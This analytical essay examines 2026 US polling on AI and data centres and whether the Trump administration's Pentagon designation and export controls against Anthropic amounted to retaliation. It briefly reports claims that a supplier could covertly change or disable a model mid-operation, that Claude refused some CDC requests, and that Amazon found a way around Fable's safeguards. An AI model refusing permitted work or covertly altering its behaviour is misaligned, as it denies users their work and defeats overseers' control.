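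Pro-growth Democrats, such as Governors Gavin Newsom of California and Jared Polis of Colorado, want AI investment and prefer lighter rules. Both governors leave office in January 2027. Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder transparency law a year later. Polis signed a law against discrimination by automated systems in 2024 despite reservations, and later pressed legislators to rewrite it.

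Voters' trust in the parties on AI also varies by age and gender. In the Times poll, Democrats led on the issue by 32 points among voters under 30 but trailed by 15 among those aged 45 to 64. They led by 6 points among women and trailed by 14 among men.

### Data centres

Opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, crosses all of these lines and has grown very fast. In December 2025, Navigator found slightly more people in favour of a data centre in their community than against. In February and March, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found that a clear majority of people with an opinion were opposed, and by September the UMass Poll found six opponents for every supporter.

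| Poll | Date | Support | Oppose | Net support among Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | December 2025 | 36% | 32% | +15 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 21% | 49% | −10 |
| UMass Poll | September 2026 | 11% | 65% | −34 |

The three pollsters worded their questions differently, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a shift from a 4-point lead to a 54-point deficit. Republicans remain friendlier to data centres than Democrats, who opposed a local one by 57% to 17% in Annenberg's survey, but Republicans in the UMass poll still opposed one by 52% to 18%. Among Trump's strongest supporters, the most receptive group in that poll, 42% were opposed and 25% in favour. Trump's support for the industry has not won his voters over on data centres, probably because they can see, hear and pay for the effects.

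Respondents to the UMass Poll cited the environment and natural resources, land use and disruption, distrust of AI and its industry, and utility bills as reasons for opposing data centers. Only the distrust concerns AI companies, so people who don't distrust AI can oppose data centers alongside people who do.

Data centres divide the factions internally. Republicans who want to beat China need the computing power but may not want the data centres near their homes. DeSantis proposed letting local governments refuse large ones, which put him close to Sanders on this issue, though the two agree on little else. Organised labour is also split, because construction unions want the work. In Navigator's December survey, voters found high-paying union jobs and local economic growth the most appealing benefits of a data centre. The argument for building with protections for consumers and the environment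 had net support of +44, compared with +4 for slowing or stopping construction. Opinion has since hardened, and a repeat of that test could well give a different result.

All of this applies to safety-focused labs too. Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres in Texas and New York in November 2025, and how carefully it tests its models doesn't affect the electricity bills of people living nearby. If most voters come to know AI companies mainly through data centres, they will learn little that distinguishes one company from another.

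### AI in the midterm vote

AI had very little salience a few months before the election. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2% of voters named AI as the biggest issue facing the country and another 2% as the second biggest. Cost of living had a combined 45%. Quinnipiac found the same Democratic lead of 13 points on both issues, so the estimate of net votes gained gives

$$0.45 \times 13 \approx 5.9 \text{ points} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.04 \times 13 \approx 0.5 \text{ points}$$

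Voters preferred Democrats equally on AI and the cost of living, but the cost of living helped the party more than ten times as much. AI's share of voters' concerns had probably risen by November, after the September warnings, but it would have had to grow many times over to rival that of prices.

This measure can miss issues that matter intensely to a few people. Only 2% named abortion in Puck's poll, yet abortion affects elections. If the 4% who named AI all voted for whichever candidate was tougher on the companies, they could decide a close race.

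Exit polls are poorly suited to detecting such a small effect. They usually ask voters to pick the most important issue from a short list, and the main national exit poll offered only five issues in 2024. If the 2026 list was as short, AI was probably not on it. The evidence therefore has to come from judgements such as Hashim's, that AI mattered mainly in some local races and ballot measures.

AIPI's *New Polling* (2026) found that voters in closely contested places wanted safeguards on AI. AIPI surveyed likely voters early in 2026 in ten contested House districts and eight states, including Georgia, Michigan, Maine and North Carolina. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. But people often don't act on the preferences they state, as Battiston and colleagues found with their petition.

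A candidate who campaigns on AI and wins may have won for other reasons. In November 2025, the Democrat John McAuliff unseated a Republican in Virginia's legislature after campaigning hard against data centres, in a part of the state that has more of them than almost anywhere in the world. But the Democratic candidate for governor, Abigail Spanberger, won by about 15 points on the same day, which would have helped any Democrat in a close district. Measuring the effect of the data centre issue would require comparing candidates like McAuliff with Democrats who ran in similar districts and hardly mentioned it. The same problem applies to every Democrat who won in November 2026 on a promise to rein in AI companies, since the party gained almost everywhere.

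## When government pressure on an AI company is retaliation

Hostile voters can do little to an AI company by themselves, but officials can cancel its contracts, restrict its exports or warn its customers away. Officials may do these things out of hostility, but they also do them for good reasons. Anyone who argues that nobody would defend a punished lab therefore has to distinguish punishment from ordinary government action. The Trump administration's two actions against Anthropic in 2026 are the obvious test cases.

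State retaliation is a burden that a government imposes on a company because of the company's speech, refusals or political ties, and that exceeds what the government's stated purpose requires. Both the motive and the excess are necessary, so an official who hates a company but does only what the job requires has not retaliated, and neither has one who overreacts out of honest fear.

### Ordinary decisions that hurt a company

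A government can choose another AI supplier without retaliating against the first. If the Pentagon wants a model without restrictions and a competitor sells one, Anthropic loses the sale and has no more cause for complaint than any other losing bidder. A government can also enforce an existing rule without retaliating, for example by fining a lab that exported a controlled product without a licence.

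A government can also put pressure on a company by making a new rule. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The clause hurt Anthropic more than suppliers that had no limits on use to give up, but it applied to all of them.

Officials can disguise retaliation as any of these decisions. An agency can enforce a rule only against its critics, or write a rule that only one company is likely to break. One way to help expose this is to check whether officials would treat a politically friendly firm the same way for the same conduct. If not, that suggests a political motive. Another is to check whether the measure goes beyond the stated need.

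Both tests have weaknesses. There is seldom a friendly firm that did exactly the same thing, so the comparison is often partly hypothetical. Officials can also describe their need so vaguely, for example as a need for "trust", that no measure could exceed it.

### NRA v. Vullo

American courts deal with retaliation mainly through the First Amendment, which protects speech but not every refusal to do business. The leading recent case is *NRA v. Vullo*, a unanimous 2024 Supreme Court decision. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator under a Democratic governor. In 2018, after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, she urged insurers and banks to reconsider their business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group. The NRA alleged in its complaint that she also privately told executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook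 violations in their other policies if they stopped insuring gun groups.

Some of the insurance sold under the NRA's name did break New York law, so Vullo had a legitimate reason to act. The justices held that the NRA still had a valid First Amendment claim if its allegations were true. An official may criticise an organisation, urge others to avoid it and pursue real violations, but she may not use her powers to threaten other businesses to punish or suppress the organisation's speech. To decide whether an official made a threat, judges consider her wording and tone, her power over the listener, how the listener understood her, and whether she mentioned consequences.

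The alleged offer to Lloyd's fails both tests. Under it, Vullo would have ignored the same violations in policies for other groups, and Lloyd's would have had to stop selling the NRA even lawful policies, which enforcing insurance law did not require.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts of the Pentagon dispute, most of them undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person approving each strike. Officials accepted those terms, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility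 clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. From December, he and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged courteous emails and draft contract terms while both sides argued their case in the press.

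Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He warned that he might instead get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

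Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. Duffy reports in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move smoothly to another supplier.

President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he posted that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, allowing six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase them out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

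Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment only afterwards, on Monday 2 March. He was still negotiating with Anthropic at the time, and Pentagon regulations give that task to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth made the formal designation the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

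### The government's case

The administration's first argument is that commanders need to know software will work as instructed in the middle of an operation. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits, and that AI models are opaque enough for such a change to go unnoticed.

Officials also pointed to earlier incidents. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In December, according to Michael, Anthropic proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time when it wanted an exception to a limit. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The Pentagon also argued that ending only its own contract would leave Claude in other contractors' products, which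 is a reasonable objection to simply switching suppliers.

The second argument is that elected officials and the people they appoint should control military decisions. Under "all lawful uses", Congress, the courts and the president set the limits on surveillance and weapons, whereas Anthropic's terms let a company that voters cannot remove set some of them. If one supplier may forbid autonomous weapons, another may forbid using its software to defend a particular ally. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

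Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more careful version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

The concern that a supplier could control how the Pentagon fights is a good reason for the Pentagon not to buy Claude. It is a much weaker reason to stop others from buying it, since a company that has left the Pentagon's systems has no such control. Amodei had acknowledged that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and had offered to leave.

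The reliability argument weakened in the California case. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot see what the military asks it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it. Government lawyers stopped relying on the danger of a wartime shutdown and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining concern was that Anthropic might hide a change in a future version. Any AI supplier could do that, so the only difference was whether the Pentagon trusted Anthropic.

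A buyer of AI has reason to care about trust. Tests of an opaque model can miss problems, so the buyer has to rely more on the seller's intentions than it would when buying a truck. At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But if loss of trust alone justifies any measure, officials can punish any critic by saying they no longer trust it.

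### The two tests applied to the Pentagon

OpenAI seems to be the friendly firm that the first test requires. Hours after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, with limits on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons. If those limits matched Anthropic's, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for terms it then accepted from OpenAI.

OpenAI's terms may not have matched Anthropic's. Duffy notes that OpenAI could enforce its terms only by ending the contract. According to a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". If he was right, OpenAI had conceded what Anthropic refused to, and the comparison is weaker evidence of favouritism than it first seems.

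Comparing how the government treated Anthropic before and after their dispute is more useful. The company's limits on surveillance and weapons were already in force when the Pentagon cleared it for classified work, and officials recorded no supply-chain concern about it before March 2026. The limits themselves were therefore not what alarmed them. What changed was that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop the limits, the company refused, and the dispute became public.

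Officials' words also point to a political motive. Trump wrote of "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth of "Silicon Valley ideology". Duffy reports that more than a week before the deadline, a senior defence official told Axios that the Pentagon would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price". A politically friendly firm that refused the same clause would probably have lost its contract too, but it is hard to imagine the president describing it in these terms or banning it from every agency.

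The second test has a clearer answer, because the measures can be compared one by one with the need for reliable military software.

| Measure | Whom it affected | Did the stated need require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon stops buying Claude | The Pentagon's own systems | Yes, if officials would not accept the limits |
| Supply-chain-risk designation, 3 March | Pentagon systems, including contractors' products for them | Disputed |
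| Trump's order, 27 February | Every federal agency, including the housing finance regulator | No |
| Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic, 27 February | All business between Anthropic and any military contractor | No, and government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed it |

The size of the potential loss also suggests that the government's measures were excessive. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, while Anthropic told the court that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the agreement's annual value. Companies have reason to estimate high in a lawsuit, but a much lower estimate would still far exceed that value.

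The order to all agencies and the ban on contractors' dealings therefore meet the definition of state retaliation. The designation is a harder case, because if the Pentagon would not accept Claude's limits, it had a real interest in keeping Claude out of its contractors' products.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had based the designation on a 2010 law covering national security systems and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 law go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on 9 March.

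The early rulings differed. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military buys AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

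Lin's final decision came on 27 August. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government could then win only by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, not merely that it could have.

The government argued that a contract dispute involves no protected speech. Lin rejected this argument, relying on *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat pressure on a group's business relationships as purely commercial. Hegseth's order to contractors also resembles Vullo's alleged offer to Lloyd's, since both used other companies' fear of the government to isolate the target.

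Government lawyers also argued that Anthropic would have faced the same designation if it had refused without speaking publicly. Lin found that the government's files did not mention a supply-chain risk until the dispute had become public. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Lin ruled that the measures were unconstitutional retaliation and that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the older law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which requires an "adversary" who may sabotage a system. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

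On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled the other way by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that officials considered essential, not because the company supports more AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

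The majority also read the 2018 law broadly. The law covers people who sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive required. The majority focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA is a trade association for technology companies and supported Anthropic in the case, but the quotation is clear. Under this reading, a supplier that openly builds limits into its product can be a supply-chain risk.

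Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. Her dissent concerned the meaning of the statute, so it was not a finding that the Pentagon retaliated. Republican presidents appointed all three judges, Trump choosing Katsas and Rao and George H. W. Bush choosing Henderson, so the panel did not divide by party.

The courts disagreed partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed the president's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and the designation under the older law. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law, which looks more like a buyer's decision than the other measures do. The 2018 law also covers risks from any person, not only an adversary.

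Hegseth made both designations on the same day after the same dispute, so the courts disagree about why he acted. On the majority's account, the Pentagon would have excluded Claude even if Anthropic had refused the clause without mentioning it in public. Judge Lin thought the government had failed to prove that.

The timing supports each of them on a different point. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and demanded a signature rather than silence, which supports the view that the refusal was the main cause. But the threat also followed weeks of press coverage, and the harshest measures, announced in language about arrogance and ideology, came a day after Amodei's statement. The likeliest explanation is that Anthropic would have lost its place at the Pentagon over the refusal even without the public quarrel, and that the quarrel made the punishment much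 broader.

The definition of state retaliation includes punishing a company for refusing a demand as well as for speaking, so it is much broader than what the First Amendment prohibits. Even if a court correctly finds that the Pentagon acted because of a contract term, officials may still have retaliated by doing more than the dispute required.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. He bases this on a small sample of three major cases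 since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. If the court agrees to rehear the case, it will normally set aside the panel's judgment while it reconsiders.

Until then the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, and it may already be affecting other companies. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

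### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

The second case began in June 2026, when the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. In April, Anthropic had held Mythos back from general release and shared it only with a small group of partners. It had just released Fable, a version with extra safeguards against hacking, to the public. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the controls in effect forced both models offline. An AI service open to anyone online cannot easily keep out every foreign user.

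The department told Anthropic that it was using its power over technology that foreign militaries or spy agencies might obtain, but gave no public explanation. Anthropic said the trigger seemed to be a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a possible way around Fable's safeguards, but it disputed how serious the finding was.

Two facts favour the government here. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it had little reason to invent a problem that would hurt the company. Officials had also considered controls a few weeks earlier, when Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, but they held off after Anthropic withdrew that access. Officials who wanted to punish Anthropic would have had less reason to hold off.

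The comparison with other companies is less reassuring. OpenAI also had a model with powerful hacking abilities, and members of Congress from both parties asked Commerce whether rivals should expect the same treatment. If someone had also shown how to evade OpenAI's safeguards through a flaw as serious as Fable's, and Commerce did nothing, that would be strong evidence of retaliation. Commerce's inaction would be only weak evidence if OpenAI's model had no such flaw.

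The controls may have gone further than necessary. Commerce could have required Anthropic to fix the flaw, or temporarily limited Fable to users whose identity the company had checked. Mythos was already available only to selected partners, so a control on every foreign user is harder to justify for that model, unless officials doubted that Anthropic was choosing its partners carefully. The South Korean episode gave them some reason to doubt it.

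The controls did not keep Fable off the market permanently. By November Anthropic was offering a later version, Fable 5.2, which the research group Epoch AI was comparing with OpenAI's best public model. It is unclear when or on what terms Commerce lifted the June controls, though the terms would be good evidence of its motive. The controls look like a blunt security measure if Commerce lifted them once Anthropic had closed the gap in Fable's safeguards, but like leverage if it asked for something unrelated in return, such as a concession in the Pentagon dispute.

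The available evidence of retaliation is much weaker for the export controls than for the February measures. Many people suspected retaliation anyway, and the administration was partly responsible. Its officials had called the company an enemy in February, which made it harder for them to persuade people in June that they were acting on a technical warning.

### A Democratic administration and a conservative lab

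Readers' opinions of Trump, favorable or unfavorable, may bias their judgment of whether the Pentagon case was retaliation. Readers can check for this by asking whether they would reach the same conclusion if the political parties were reversed.

Suppose a Democrat becomes president in 2029. An AI lab whose founder campaigned for Republicans sells its model to the Department of Health and Human Services, on terms that forbid using it to search medical records for gun owners. The department demands the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. The founder refuses and explains why on television. The president calls the company "far-right extremists", orders every agency to stop using its products and bars hospitals that take federal money from doing business with it.

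The administration could make the same arguments as Trump's. It could say that doctors need software that doesn't refuse requests in an emergency, and that an elected president, not a technology executive, should decide how to protect public health. These would be fair reasons for the department to buy another model, but they wouldn't explain why the Treasury must stop using this one or why a hospital cannot use it to write letters.

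A conservative could answer that war is different, which is partly right. Judges defer more to the government on military questions, and the appeals court's April order relied on the fact that the country was fighting. This helps the Pentagon justify its designation, but it doesn't help justify an order that also covered the agency regulating housing finance.

The appeals court's ruling would also help the Democratic president, because if a company's motives do not matter, a conservative lab's limits are as much a supply-chain risk as Anthropic's. The 2018 law gives its powers to the heads of civilian agencies as well as the defence secretary. The health secretary would have to claim a national security reason, such as the safety of medical records, but would not have to show that the lab meant harm.

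The tests can also show that a Democratic administration is not retaliating. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. An administration that declined to buy Grok after that would be making an ordinary purchasing decision, provided it would also refuse a friendlier company's model that did the same. If it then told defence contractors to stop buying satellite launches from Musk's SpaceX, it would be retaliating.

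In *Vullo*, a Democratic state's regulator was accused of using her powers against a conservative group, the National Rifle Association (NRA). The American Civil Liberties Union, which disagrees with the NRA about guns, represented it before the Supreme Court and later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The NRA won at the Supreme Court, but in 2025 a lower court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

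## Whether voters would defend a safety-focused lab

Anthropic's lawsuits took six months to produce two final rulings that disagree, so a punished lab cannot count on judges to rescue it quickly. Voters might protect it instead, if officials expected to lose votes by punishing a company. One pessimistic argument holds that officials have nothing to fear. It has four premises:

1. Most people distrust AI companies.
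2. Their distrust extends to the safety-focused lab, despite the limits it sets on its own products.
3. The voters likeliest to sympathise with the lab are the ones most hostile to its industry, while the industry's friends follow the president.
4. Whatever sympathy remains is too weak to cost officials anything.

The conclusion depends mostly on voters' sympathy being weak. Officials can punish even a popular lab if that sympathy has no political consequences for them. But an unpopular lab may still be safe if punishing it would hurt officials politically, because people sometimes object to how a government treats someone they dislike, as the American Civil Liberties Union did when it represented the NRA.

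### Distrust of the companies and of the government

Most people distrust AI companies. In the June survey published as AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 62% of likely voters wanted the government to lead on safety standards and 24% wanted the companies to. Support for government leadership differed little by party, at 67% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans.

But few people trust the government with AI either. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, paid Morning Consult to poll 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026, two days before Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 14% trusted AI companies most to make decisions about AI, and 14% trusted the military most. More people chose an independent review board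 (22%) than any other group, and 25% were not sure.

Morning Consult also surveyed 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026). In the full results, 61% had little or no trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them. The sponsor was not neutral, since its vice president for policy had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

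In both the AIPI and ITIF polls, the majority chose the stricter option, though this meant favoring government in one and companies in the other. AIPI asked people to choose between government standards and companies policing themselves. In the ITIF poll, 67% thought technology companies had a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government wanted to use them differently. Many people seem to want limits on AI whether government or companies set them, so their distrust of AI companies does not automatically put them on the government's side.

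### What people thought of Anthropic

Anthropic did not clearly share the AI industry's poor reputation in the spring of 2026. It ranked 15th in the Axios Harris reputation scores, though only people who knew the company could rate it.

The polling firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 adults open questions about AI between 23 March and 3 April and recorded their spoken answers. According to its report, *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), most had little to say about particular companies because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. Several of those with opinions praised Anthropic for its position on surveillance and weapons. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the government, and xAI drew the most criticism. Slingshot says the praise for Anthropic crossed party lines, but all three admirers it quotes are Democrats.

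Some people also acted on their opinion. Claude passed ChatGPT in phone app downloads for the first time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026). Downloads measure new users, and many people already had ChatGPT, so Claude could lead in downloads and still have far fewer users. Installing a free app also takes little effort and requires no further commitment.

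Many of the people who knew of Anthropic did not distrust it, contrary to the claim that distrust extends to the safety-focused lab. The claim may still hold for people who did not know of Anthropic, since they can judge it only by the industry's reputation.

### Where the sympathy came from

A lab's sympathisers are mostly people who dislike AI. An Economist/YouGov poll of 1,563 adult citizens, taken from 6 to 9 March, asked whether AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools or whether the military should be able to use them however it wants. Respondents sided with the companies by 44% to 25%. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026) breaks the answers down by what people expected AI to do to society. Those who expected mostly harm sided with the companies by 52% to 18%. Those who expected mostly good were split, 40% for the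 companies and 45% for the military.

Pessimists made up 47% of the sample, and 52% of them supported the companies, so they accounted for about 24 of the 44 percentage points of support. Optimists, at 16% of the sample, accounted for about 6. The rest came from people with mixed expectations or none.

Voters who fear AI have a good reason to want its makers to be able to refuse dangerous uses. Pessimists see hostility toward AI as a weakness for a safety-focused lab, because voters who are hostile to an industry seem unlikely to defend one of its members. But these voters would be defending limits on dangerous uses more than the company, and they could do so without liking Anthropic.

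That also makes her support narrow, because it would not extend to a lab the government punished over something other than a limit on its products. She might even have welcomed the export controls that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June, since both models had raised fears about hacking.

The other half of the premise, that the industry's supporters follow the president, is only partly right. Optimists in YouGov's sample were divided, and their 5-point lean toward the military could easily be chance because there were only about 250 of them. Republicans sided more clearly with the military, by 47% to 24%, while Democrats sided with the companies by 64% to 10%.

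Some of that party difference is older than the dispute. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that Republicans were already more willing than Democrats to support AI-enabled weapons. In the ITIF poll, 35% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. Republicans who want such weapons would object to Anthropic's terms no matter who was president.

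Republicans also gave reasons of their own for siding with the Pentagon. In a March survey by Change Research, a pollster that works mostly for Democratic and progressive clients, several Trump voters wrote that a company that takes government money should let the government use what it paid for (*Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 2026). One Republican compared Anthropic to a fork maker that forbids customers to hold their forks in the right hand.

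Surveillance of Americans divides the parties much less than weapons do. In a Data for Progress poll of 1,251 likely voters from 6 to 8 March, 66% thought the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data, including 52% of Republicans. Only 53% of all voters polled opposed forced access for military operations, and Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) gives no Republican figure for that question. Demand Progress opposes the surveillance powers covered by the poll, so it had a strong incentive to publish a Republican majority if there was one. A lab that refused only to help with surveillance would probably get more Republican sympathy than Anthropic, which refused both uses.

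### The partisan gap when a question names the two sides

The parties disagree more about Anthropic's dispute than about the principles behind it. These polls all date from the two weeks around the designation.

| Position | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies have a responsibility to limit uses of their products | ITIF, 25 February | 73% | 65% | 8 |
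| AI companies should be allowed to rule out uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons | ITIF, 25 February | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach (asked of those aware of the dispute) | ITIF, 25 February | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| Oppose using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | ITIF, 25 February | 57% | 29% | 28 |
| AI companies should be able to restrict military use | YouGov, 6–9 March | 64% | 24% | 40 |
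| Side with Anthropic rather than Hegseth | Change Research, 8–12 March | 78% | 14% | 64 |

Party cues would produce this pattern. Few people associate either party with a position on whether companies should limit their products, but when a question names Trump's defense secretary, Republicans can tell which side is theirs and Democrats have someone to oppose. In the Change Research poll of 1,541 registered voters, 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth and only 4% of Democrats did.

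The polls in the table, however, differ in timing and in whom they questioned, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one factor. The ITIF interviews came before Trump called Anthropic "radical left" and before the designation. By the time of the March polls, the United States was also at war with Iran, which probably made Republicans less patient with a company that refused the military. The overreach question covers only people aware of the dispute, who follow politics more closely than average and are usually more partisan. ITIF and YouGov questioned adults, many of whom never vote, while Change Research questioned registered voters.

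The polls also worded their questions differently. Change Research told people that Anthropic's rules were meant to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth thought AI companies had a duty to support national defence without conditions. YouGov's question named neither Anthropic nor Hegseth. But in the published questionnaire (The Economist/YouGov, 2026), it comes after nine questions about the war in Iran and one about whether Trump should fire Hegseth, so many respondents already had the administration in mind.

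The ITIF and YouGov questions on whether companies may restrict military uses come closest to a comparison over time. Between 25 February and early March, support fell from 43% to 24% among Republicans and rose from 58% to 64% among Democrats. Trump attacked Anthropic between the two polls, and a party cue would move opinion in these directions. However, only ITIF's question mentioned domestic surveillance. Republicans are more sympathetic to the companies on surveillance than on any other part of the dispute, so leaving it out could explain much of the fall in their support.

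Change Research asked the same people both a general question and a specific one, so differences between samples can't explain the change in their answers. When the question named nobody, 42% thought the company should decide how the military uses its technology, 17% thought the military should be able to use it regardless, and 23% wanted a compromise. When the question named Anthropic and Hegseth, support for the company rose by 5 points to 47% and support for the military by 14 points to 31%. Part of these increases came from people who had wanted a compromise, which the specific question didn't offer. No pollster seems to have measured the effect of Hegseth's name by adding it to the question for a random half of a sample.

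Forced-choice questions also hide how many people would rather not pick a side. Morning Consult asked in a March poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation what the government should do if an AI company refused to allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Negotiating was the most popular answer, at 41%, and 31% were not sure. Another 12% would compel the company to allow these uses, and 16% would ban it from doing business in the country, which goes further than anything the administration did to Anthropic.

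### A poll in which more people approved of the penalty

By contrast, when the marketing firm TEAM LEWIS surveyed 1,000 people in the United States in March, 48% approved of labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, 24% disapproved and 28% were unsure. Robbins (2026), who reports the result, does not say how the firm found its respondents, whether it weighted their answers or exactly what it asked. He concludes that defence technology companies need better communications, which his firm sells. This commercial interest is a reason for caution, though it gives the firm no obvious motive to make the label look popular.

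Of the same respondents, 61% thought private AI companies should have a major or limited say in military uses of AI, and 24% thought the government alone should decide. More than half worried at least somewhat that Anthropic's case would discourage other companies from speaking up about dangerous military uses.

The simplest explanation is that "supply-chain risk" sounds like the result of a technical inspection, and a person who has never heard of the dispute has little reason to reject an official warning about a supplier. ITIF's poll pushed respondents in the opposite direction by offering the phrase "government overreach that sets a dangerous precedent". People who know little about a dispute tend to accept whichever description they hear, so their reaction would depend heavily on whether the news presents a penalty as a security finding or as a punishment.

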